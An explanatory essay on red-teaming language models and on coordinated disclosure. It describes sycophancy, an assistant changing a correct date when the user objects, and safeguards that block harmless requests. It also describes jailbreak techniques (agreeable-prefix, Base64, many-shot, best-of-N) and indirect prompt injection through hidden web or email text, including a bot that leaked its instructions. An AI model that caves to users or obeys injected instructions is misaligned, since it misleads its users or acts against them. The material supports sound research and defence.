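# Probing language models with prompts and disclosing what is found

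## What prompt testing is, and how security flaws are normally disclosed

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Companies build the result into chat assistants, search pages, coding tools and help desks. The text given to the model is called the prompt. Prompt testing means writing and varying prompts to find where the model fails. Developers test their own models before release and often afterwards. Government institutes and hired specialists also test models, as do academics, hobbyists and customers who haven't been asked to.

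Some of what testers find is trivial, and some of it would help a criminal. Software security has long had a routine for dangerous findings. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker gets some time to repair the product, and then the public hears about it. Whether that routine suits language models depends a good deal on which part of the system failed.

### One request, several layers

People seldom use a language model on its own. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and put any appointments in the calendar.

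The company that offers the assistant has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see, such as "be brief," "reply in the user's language," and "never delete a message without asking." Software puts these instructions before the user's request. In many products, a separate AI system called a safeguard classifier then reads the text. It blocks whatever it scores as dangerous and lets a request about appointments through.

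The model now writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Here the first output is a tool call, a line in a fixed format that makes the surrounding program fetch the mail. The program adds the messages to the text so far, and the model continues, calling the calendar tool and then writing the summary. Another classifier may check the output before the user sees it, and some developers also run one on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs.

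Developers also train the model itself to decline requests they consider dangerous, a safeguard called refusal training. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), traces how developers added classifiers on top of this training, so a harmful request has to get past several machine-learning systems instead of one.

Any of these layers can fail. The system prompt may contradict itself, and even a clear one is only text that the model usually follows. A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block an innocent one, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards cautious enough to stop some harmless requests. As CNAS explains, refusal training teaches a model only an approximate line between what to answer and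 what to refuse, so it will handle some inputs wrongly. Tools can make failures more harmful. For example, an assistant that can send mail may mislead not only its user but also other people, in the user's name.

The fetched emails are a problem because they reach the model in the same stretch of text as the system prompt and the user's request. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to put the company's and the user's instructions above anything in an email, but the model only learns a tendency to do so. Language models lack the separation between commands and data that is possible in an ordinary database application. Programmers there can send the two by separate routes, so that nothing a customer types into a name field will run as a command.

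Random sampling also means that a single try proves little. If a prompt gets past the safeguards in 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64 per cent for 20 attempts and 95 per cent for 60. An attacker who can easily keep retrying will get through, but a developer who tries the same prompt five times will usually see nothing wrong and may dismiss the report. Testers therefore quote an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret unless they say whether it is a share of attempts or of test requests. The share of attempts that succeed can be small even when repeated attempts eventually succeed on close to 100 per cent of test requests.

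### Four kinds of finding

The same email assistant can fail in ways that call for quite different responses. If a message proposes lunch "a week on Friday" and the assistant enters the wrong date, that is a capability failure. Nobody attacked the assistant, and a better model would probably get the date right.

Now suppose the assistant reads the date correctly, the user says it must be the Friday before, and the assistant agrees and changes the entry. The model can do the task, but it tends to go along with the user. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it is an example of unwanted behaviour.

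In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the safeguards withhold. For example, a developer might train an assistant not to write insulting messages about colleagues. A user asks for one and is refused, but then gets the insults by asking for an office comedy scene in which a character reads such a message aloud. The second request looks more like the fiction that the model learned to help with than the abuse that it learned to refuse. A trick that works for this one topic is a narrow jailbreak. Testers call a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on a wide range of forbidden topics. CNAS gives the example of the "Do Anything Now" prompt, which circulated in ChatGPT's early days.

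In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a newsletter might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI that processes it to add "buy a cake" to Monday's calendar. The user asks an AI for a summary and later finds the entry. The prank is harmless, but the sender has used the user's own access to change a private calendar, which is close to what security engineers have always meant by a break-in. In a jailbreak, the person typing already has every right to use the product, and any victim is someone else.

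All four can count as flaws in a broad sense. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The wrong lunch date is the doubtful case, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, whose maker gains little from a report that one message got through but can use a report of an easy way to get messages past it. The paper allows for exceptions, since some failures are unacceptable even once. The same distinction applies well to prompts, where a repeatable method usually matters more than one bad transcript.

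### The ordinary route for a software flaw

Security specialists use a narrower term, vulnerability, for a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read its data, alter that data or knock the system out. Suppose a researcher discovers that a home router lets anyone on the internet log in as administrator. The researcher would usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The steps below follow the practice of Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which acts as a go-between for finders and developers.

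1. The finder writes a report and sends it privately to the developer, whom the security trade calls the vendor. A finder who gets no reply, or whose discovery affects many vendors, can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.
2. The recipient triages the report: checks that the weakness is real and ranks it against the others in the queue. CERT/CC declines some valid reports because they are minor or because it lacks the staff time.
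3. CERT/CC sets an embargo, typically 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor, though the finder can negotiate another date.
4. The vendor develops and tests a fix. If other companies build the same code into their products, they receive the patch privately before publication where possible.
5. The vendor or the coordinator assigns a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability.
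6. One or two weeks before the date, CERT/CC shows the vendor and the finder a draft of its advisory, the public notice that describes the problem and tells people how to get the patch.
7. On the agreed day the parties publish, the record goes to the CVE List, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds an entry.

Router owners then still have to install the patch, so CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* treats disclosure as a process rather than an event. Throughout it, participants keep asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know. CERT/CC controls its own timetable and notices, but finders can publish whenever they like, so the embargo is voluntary. If the vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway.

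The CVE system dates from 1999. The MITRE corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship, and authorised bodies called CVE Numbering Authorities assign most of the identifiers, each for products within its own scope. Many of these authorities are vendors, so a vendor can be the first to decide whether its own product has a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), the other authorities should agree when a supplier decides that its product has one. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor that is a numbering authority the first chance to assign an identifier, but lets CERT/CC assign one if the vendor declines. A vendor that objects to someone else's entry can have it marked as disputed.

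A CVE number does not indicate how severe a vulnerability is. The security industry rates severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of ratings into a score from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score below 4 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or above is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the NVD, warns that CVSS does not measure risk. The NVD's analysts rate only a vulnerability's innate characteristics, not whether anyone is exploiting it or how much a given organisation depends on the product. Even for ordinary software, the score depends partly on how much the vendor chooses to reveal, because the analysts assume the worst about withheld details and give a 10 to a vulnerability with no published details at all.

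The disclosure system is now under strain. The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. An analyst at the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. The NVD now focuses its scoring and annotation on known exploited vulnerabilities, software that the federal government uses, and critical software, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. Publishing an advisory, which lets attackers study the fix before everyone has installed it, has also become more dangerous. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The analysts attributed the rise to faster attacks on serious flaws rather than a surge in previously unknown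 ones, and thought attackers might be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a product.

### How the 45 days came about

In the early years of networked computing, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor and did nothing more. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the internet. On 6 December DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) lists the team's duties as responding to threats, coordinating research, finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and making users more aware of security.

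The team, now called CERT/CC, became a clearing house that verified reports, alerted vendors, and published only once a fix was ready. A 2001 essay on the Information Security News mailing list argued that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, because nothing would be published without a fix.

Impatient researchers turned to full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw's details for everyone. Their main forum was Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. Rauch, a founder of the company that ran the list, defended the practice in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (1999). Rauch argued that people who favor secrecy assume the honest finder discovered the flaw first, when attackers have often known about it for months, and that working attacks tend to appear between the private report and the patch. The evidence was largely anecdotal. Rauch cited a published attack on Microsoft's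 web server that left millions of machines exposed but led to few break-ins, and conceded that nobody can tell what would have happened if a given flaw had stayed secret. Marcus Ranum, a firewall expert who opposed full disclosure, told a conference in July 2000 that it was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning attackers whose only skill is running other people's tools.

CERT/CC adopted a compromise that October. It would publish every vulnerability reported to it, whether or not a patch existed, 45 days after the initial report, except in unusual cases (CERT/CC, 2000). It would still not publish exploit code (working attack programs). In *CERT to disclose software flaws*, Lemos (2000) quoted the team leader, Shawn Hernan, on the public's interest in knowing the risk and the vendors' interest in having enough time. Neither camp was fully satisfied. Alan Paller of the SANS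 Institute, a security training body, objected that the "bad guys don't need 45 days", Government Technology reported. Elias Levy of SecurityFocus thought exploit code was sometimes necessary because some vendors would not fix a problem until they saw proof of it.

CERT/CC still uses a 45-day deadline. It defends this from experience rather than data, saying that large organisations already find the deadline tough and that a shorter one would not realistically help. The deadline works mostly through incentives, because the vendor knows the flaw will become public, and the finder, who knows this too, has less reason to publish immediately. In *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the result an "uneasy truce" and saw it weaken when researchers turned to phone companies and device makers that had never been part of it.

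### What people dispute about language models

AI developers are also newcomers to vulnerability disclosure, and their products fit its established practices less well. It is not settled whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The CVE rules refer both to harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability and to violations of a security policy. A jailbreak violates the developer's usage policy, but it may not compromise any account or server. The rules also advise against counting a bypass of a detection product as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product fails to catch a specific pattern that it is explicitly claimed to catch. Cattell and colleagues note that an attack that copied the email-filtering model of the security company Proofpoint received a CVE number, while a way to evade the malware detector of its competitor Cylance received a CERT/CC notice but no number.

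It is just as unclear whom to tell. CERT/CC faced this problem when it issued a notice that carefully altered inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to its data. No single vendor was responsible for the flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) observes that the inventors of the method could not repair other people's products and that nobody had a list of the products affected. A jailbreak can likewise work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that 8 coordinate with other organisations and only 3 accept anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed. Some people post their jailbreaks on social media, while others want governments to be told first.

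The old dispute over publishing exploit code is sharper for jailbreaks. A researcher can describe the router's login fault without supplying a program that abuses it, but a jailbreak prompt is itself the exploit, so an exact description may be all a reader needs to reproduce it.

There is also no agreed judge of severity. CVSS rates damage to a system, but the harm from a jailbreak depends on how much more the model's answers let someone do than they could do already. For example, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic called the finding potentially narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence, while the government cited a highly credible partner. CNAS recounts that the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether,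 while the two sides still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

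## How practitioners find failures with prompts

A verbal report of a jailbreak, such as the one Anthropic said it received about Claude Fable 5, may leave out which prompts worked, how often they worked, or what the model wrote in reply. A careful tester can supply these details, but many of the people who first tried to break chat assistants could not have, because they kept hardly any records.

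### The first testers

Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 practitioners for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, security testers, students, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

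Most of the practitioners interviewed probed models in their own time, for fun or out of curiosity. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems openly. A few did it for a living, and many enjoyed the attention that a good screenshot brought. All of them said they meant no harm, as one would expect from people who post their methods in public and agree to an interview. We can therefore learn little about criminals from the study.

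Inie and colleagues sorted the methods testers described into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Some testers rewrote a request in code or in an encoding. Others borrowed from human persuasion, invented a world with different rules, gave the model a role to play, or regenerated the response until it changed. Besides forbidden answers, testers looked for false statements, leaked personal data and bias. One participant described a grid with sensitive attributes such as race, gender and age along one side and ways of provoking the model along the other. Filling in the grid shows whether the model fails more often on some groups than on others.

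An attempt usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, and one participant compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete". Most participants had no system for storing prompts or outputs, though many thought they should have one. This mattered because developers kept updating their models, and a prompt that worked one week could fail the next. A tester who hasn't noted the model version and settings can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the first success was luck.

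### A test from start to finish

The procedure is easiest to follow with a harmless failure, such as the email assistant changing a correct lunch date because the user objected. The tester hypothesizes that the assistant gives up correct answers when users disagree with it.

The tester next writes a threat model, which normally says who the attacker is, what access they have, how many tries they get and what they stand to gain. For example, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) assumes an attacker who can type into the chat but cannot change the system prompt or edit earlier messages. Sycophancy has no attacker, so the tester instead writes down which users it would affect and how a wrong date would harm them.

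Testers often rush this step. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise the field for looking for flaws in the model while neglecting the product, its users and the organisation around it. They would start before the system is built, by asking whether it will serve people's interests and how it could work against them. For the calendar, those questions might lead to a confirmation screen showing the old and new dates, which could prevent more missed lunches than a less agreeable model would.

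The tester then writes a baseline request, which here asks for the date without adding an objection. If the assistant gets this wrong, it lacks the capability, and the trial gives no evidence about sycophancy. Jailbreak testers need the opposite baseline, a plainly worded request that the model refuses. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, started with 100 harmful requests and used only those that the model explicitly refused when asked directly. Without that check, a tester may conclude that a jailbreak worked when the model would have answered anyway.

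The tester then writes versions of the prompt that each change one thing. In one, the user says "I think that's wrong" and gives no reason. In another, the user neutrally asks the assistant to check again. In a third, the assistant gives the wrong date and the user rightly objects. This last version is needed because an assistant that never changed its answer would pass the other tests and be useless. Wei and colleagues used the same method to find which part of a jailbreak made it work. One of their attacks told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable opening phrase. When they replaced that phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, so the attack depended on the agreeable wording and not just on dictating how the reply began.

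Each version needs many trials, each in a fresh session because earlier messages affect later replies. Suppose the assistant gives the right date in 48 of 50 baseline trials, and keeps it in 46 of 50 after the neutral request but only 25 of 50 after the objection. The objection is then the likely cause of the drop. A single trial of each version could easily have shown no difference.

The results also depend on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Wei and colleagues set it to 0 to reduce noise, then confirmed that their best attacks still worked at temperature 1. Testing at a higher temperature is useful because a low one can hide rare outputs that ordinary users will eventually see.

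A short program can check a date, but most outputs need a person or another model to judge them. The tester should write the scoring rules before looking at any results. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) gives a good example of a written protocol. The study fixed the scoring in advance, used a new session for every trial, gave confidence intervals and named the exact models. It also dated the results to between 20 August and 10 September 2025, so that nobody would take them for permanent facts about those models. The record should also include the system prompt and any connected tools, because the same model can behave differently in another product.

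Finally, the tester finds out how far the failure extends by trying other dates, then questions unrelated to dates, then other models. Wei and colleagues developed their attacks on 32 harmful requests and tried the best ones on 317 others they had not looked at before. A method that works only on the requests used to develop it is a much smaller finding than one that also works on new requests.

### Why the same kinds of prompt keep working

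Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, and later work still builds on both. The first, which they called "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt can tell the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, then tends to carry on with the answer because a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes in ordinary text. Another attack imposed style rules that prohibited the usual wording of a refusal. When the researchers reversed the rules, the attack failed on every request in the set.

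Their other explanation was mismatched generalization. A model learns general abilities from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without recognising that it should refuse. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and it answered encoded requests that it refused in plain English. Translations, ciphers and odd output formats can get past refusals for the same reason.

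Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the test requests against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 in the development set. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate. The experiments show that the two ideas are good guides to building attacks, but they are weaker evidence about what happens inside the models, which the researchers could not examine. The researchers also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because more capable models can handle more forms of input that the refusal examples never covered. They called for safeguards as sophisticated as the model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes up the second idea and reports that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined, as one would expect if the combination falls outside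 the examples used in safety training.

Practitioners can also find failures with very long prompts. At the start of 2023, a model could typically process about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. A year later, some could process a million. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack in which the prompt contains many invented dialogues of an assistant answering harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. A handful of dialogues had no effect, but with enough of them, up to 256 in the tests, the model tended to follow the pattern and answer the final question.

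Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The same ability lets an assistant format an invoice after seeing three examples. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) measured the effect with −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. Across various tasks and up to hundreds of examples, −log p fell roughly as a power law, C·n^(−α), where n is the number of examples and C and α are fitted constants. If α were 0.5, four times as many examples would halve −log p. Harmless tasks followed similar curves. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

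The attack was hard to remove because it is linked to an ability that users want. Anthropic found that training the model to refuse such prompts only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent.

An attacker can also escalate requests gradually over a conversation. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed would ask how to get more paper clips, then a thousand tons of them, then a million, until the model produced a plan to turn all the matter on Earth into paper clips. Each request goes only a little further than one the model has already accepted, and its earlier answers stay in the text it continues. This could plausibly make the model more likely to comply, but recent evidence is mixed on whether gradual escalation works better than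 a good opening request.

### What more tries buy

Some attacks need hardly any skill, only repetition. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and varied each at random by shuffling characters, changing capital letters and adding typing noise. They sent new variants until one produced a harmful answer or they reached a limit. With a limit of 10,000 variants per request, at least one variant worked for 89 per cent of the requests on GPT-4o and 78 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a limit of 100, the figure for Claude was 41 per cent. Both models are now two years old.

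Random changes worked much better than resending the same text, which suggests that they reach inputs that the model refuses less reliably. But when the researchers reran a variant that had worked, it worked again only about 20 per cent of the time. A useful report therefore describes the search procedure and how often it succeeds, as well as a prompt that worked.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate at N tries, written ASR, roughly followed

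−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

where a and b are fitted constants. The two figures for Claude imply that b is about 0.28, so ten times as many tries would roughly halve the left-hand side. That takes the success rate from 41 per cent at 100 tries to about 62 per cent at 1,000 and 78 per cent at 10,000. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the researchers could predict the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, though they tended to guess too low where the final rate was high.

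Why a power law should appear at all is a little surprising. For a single request with a fixed chance p of success per try, the probability of failing N times in a row is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. But p differs between requests. The easy ones fall quickly and leave the hard ones behind, so the average falls more and more slowly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N it gives

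1 − ASR ≈ C·N^(−α)

where α depends on how many requests have a success chance close to zero. A small α means many stubborn requests and slow progress for the attacker. With α at 0.5, going from 100 to 1,000 tries leaves about 32 per cent of the surviving requests unbroken. If 60 per cent had survived 100 tries, 19 per cent would survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success rates at 1,000 tries, with an average error under two points, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. They also showed that ranking threats by first-try success can lead a developer to work on the wrong one. Random text changes did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than a rival method, ADV-LLM, on the first try, but overtook it by the fifteenth.

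Researchers now dispute the exact shape of the curve. Some reported that at very large N it changes from a power law to something faster. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law in the first place and suggests that the later change may come from the limited size of the test sets. This makes sense because a set of 159 requests has one hardest request, and once only that one is left, the curve has to become exponential. The forecasts remain useful over a factor of ten or so, but I would not extend them much further on a small test set.

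They also assume that each try is independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker's overall chance of success is lower than this implies if the developer suspends accounts after a run of suspicious requests, and higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

### Using models to test models

Because repetition matters so much, it makes sense to automate it. In 2022 Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, which gave testers far more prompts than people could write by hand. Later tools hold whole conversations, as does Petri, an auditing agent that Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an auditor model plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target calls. Another model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy. The calendar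 test above could run this way across hundreds of situations, but the result would depend on how well the auditor argues and how accurately the scorer judges the transcripts.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used an attacker model to try to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker had up to ten turns to reach one of five goals, such as obtaining a phishing email. Each model faced each goal once, and four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Three happened on the first turn, when the attacker presented its request as academic or technical work. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied when the attacker recast the request as a security-awareness exercise. In the other conversations, the models did not become more compliant over time, and their refusals mostly became firmer.

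That is only weak evidence against the idea that slow pressure is especially powerful, because the attacker was not good at applying it. It was trained on single-turn examples. In earlier trials with 30 turns, it began to drift from its goal after about 15 and ended up thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Ordinary models make poor attackers because they often refuse to write attacks. GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of such requests. Even the specially trained attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. Each refusal wasted a turn and made Gemini look more robust than the test had shown.

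The sample is also very small. If the 15 conversations were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 11 to 52 per cent. Claude failed in two of its five conversations and the other models failed in one each, but that difference is too small to rank them.

### What a clean result allows

Small samples mislead even more when failures are rare. An attack that works on 1 per cent of independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 tries. If a developer tries an attack 300 times and it never works, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 1 per cent. An attack with a 1 per cent success rate would still fail all 300 times about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. In general, after n failed tries with no successes, the upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering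 it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failed tries.

A developer who tries one prompt 300 times learns little about other prompts, and one who tries 300 prompts once each can miss a prompt that produces a failure a third of the time. A product with a million users will also receive requests that no test set contained. If a failure occurs on average once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, but there is a 63 per cent chance that it will occur at least once in a million requests.

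Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before they happened. Following the approach of Perez and colleagues, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it would produce the unwanted output, rather than just recording whether it succeeded. This probability can be tiny but still measurable. They then took the ten highest values in a small test set and used extreme value theory to predict the highest value in a much larger one.

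When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases. That is a wide margin, but the usual test would have found no failures at all. The researchers usually measured the probability of a particular answer or keyword, which takes less work than sampling and reading many full replies but is only a proxy for whether the model gives real help. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and a determined attacker will try to make them different. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar mathematics to 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30 per cent of them to forecast the risk in the rest.

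### When the judge is wrong

All these figures depend on which outputs testers count as failures. Nobody can read 10,000 replies to each of 159 requests, so most testers use a judge model. When successful attacks are rare, even a good judge can flag more false successes than real ones. Suppose an attack succeeds in 1 per cent of 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the successes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failed attempts. It would flag about 29 attempts, of which only 9 were real successes.

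| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Real failures | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| All attempts | about 29 | about 971 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 29 flagged replies, about 31 per cent, are real successes, and the tester will report a success rate of 2.9 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. If the true rate were 20 per cent, about 92 per cent of the replies flagged by the same judge would be real successes. Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing the result by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.029 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 1 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate is really 2.5 per cent and the tester assumes 2, the corrected rate will be about 1.6 per cent.

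Repeated sampling makes the judge's errors a bigger problem. If those errors were independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have an 87 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in 100 tries at a single request. A forecast fitted to uncorrected verdicts may then predict the judge's mistakes rather than the model's failures.

Actual judges can be less accurate than the one in this example. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, compares a judge model's verdicts with people's on 500 replies. They agreed on 90.8 per cent. The judge missed only 3 harmful replies but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of nearly 14 per cent. At that rate, if 1 per cent of replies were real successes, only about 7 per cent of flagged replies would be real successes. In all 43 false alarms, the tested model had refused and then added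 something harmless on the topic, such as how to prevent the danger.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is even more critical of automated judges. It compared their verdicts with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models under several kinds of attack, and the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. The title somewhat oversells this result, because people labelled only replies that one automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge correctly. We can infer little about accuracy over all outputs, but the result is a strong reason not to count every flagged reply as a success. In one comparison, best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Hughes and colleagues had read all their flagged outputs by hand, so this criticism applies less to their numbers than to later studies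 that skipped that step.

Judges can also undercount compliance with harmful requests. Bin Safi gave the same 900 replies and the same instructions to eight judge models, and the share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0 to 24.8 per cent. On another set of 900, a small Llama model labelled none of the replies as compliance, yet agreed with the reference judge on 78 per cent of them because most were obvious refusals. The instructions included a label for evasive replies, such as those that retreat into fiction or disclaimers, and the small judges applied it to harmful answers written as stories. Without the three small judges, the highest rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set. People found more compliance than the reference judge did, 27 per cent against 16.5 per cent on one set, though the sample was small.

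Whether published success rates are too high or too low depends on the judge, its instructions and the style of the replies. The difference between judges can be larger than the effect a study is meant to measure. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, two judges gave success rates about 30 per cent apart for the same two models. Adding more judges has limited benefit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Owiredu-Ashley's three judges all agreed on the four jailbreaks, but they were the same three models that the study was testing.

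Bin Safi proposes that anyone who publishes a success rate should also report the exact judge model, its full instructions, the number of replies under each label, the temperatures, and the share of replies that were not refusals. Reporting the label counts takes no extra work and would have immediately revealed the problem with the Llama judge. Someone reporting a single jailbreak to a developer can simply read the flagged replies, since there are only 29 in the example with 1,000 attempts.

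## Where prompt testing becomes security testing

A tester who has read the flagged replies knows which attacks worked. Whether any of them is a matter for the security team depends on what the attack gives access to, not how often it works. An attack that can copy a stranger's mailbox is a security problem even if it works only once in fifty tries, while a jailbreak that works every time may give nobody access to anything.

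Security engineers look for a trust boundary, which separates people or programs with different permissions. A bank's website has one between each customer and everyone else's accounts. Anything that crosses the boundary needs a check. A breach, in the ordinary sense, occurs when someone gains data, access or control on the other side of the boundary without permission.

### Who gained what

By this test, the sender of the newsletter that put a cake on somebody's calendar committed a breach, because only the user had permission to change the calendar. The user who got insults about a colleague did not commit one, because the jailbreak changed nobody's permissions. A jailbreak can still be more serious than a breach. Someone who uses one to get instructions for making a weapon has not broken into anything, but those instructions could do far more harm than any calendar entry.

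The same trick can cause a jailbreak or a security breach. Suppose a shop's help-desk assistant can look up any order. A customer who uses role-play to get rude verses out of it has jailbroken it, but using role-play to get another customer's address is a breach. The shop's main mistake in the second case was letting the assistant look up orders that don't belong to the person in the chat. A tester therefore needs to know what the model can access as well as what it will write.

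Boundaries also exist inside a product. Schwarz points out that every connected tool adds one, because the model's plan goes to another program and that program's reply enters the prompt. Problems arise when a later component accepts an earlier one's output without checking it, which Schwarz calls trust inheritance. For example, the assistant might save a summary of the newsletter as a note, and a scheduling program might later read the note as if the user had written it.

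### From a translation trick to other people's inboxes

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation if the sentence it was translating contained a different instruction. The software developer Simon Willison named the trick the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He explained that developers built services on GPT-3 by joining their own instruction and the customer's text into one string. Careless web programmers had long made the same mistake with SQL, the language of database commands. Within days Twitter users got a recruitment start-up's bot, which replied to any mention of remote work, to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

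These people were attacking a bot in their own conversations with it. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, asked what would happen if someone else wrote the prompt. They put instructions in invisible text on a web page. When a user opened the page beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, the hidden text could steer the assistant's answers. They called this indirect prompt injection. An attacker could plant the text on a website, in a shared code library or in an email, without needing an account on the victim's system.

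Greshake and colleagues matched the possible results to threats that security engineers already knew, including data theft, fraud, malware and denial of service. Their demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. Some of their predictions have held up well. They warned that an assistant able to both read and send mail could spread a prompt from inbox to inbox like a worm. *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, by Willison, recounts how Håkon Måløy described a closely related attack in Copilot for Word in July 2026. Copilot could copy hidden instructions from a source document into the new document it was helping to write, and from there into the next one.

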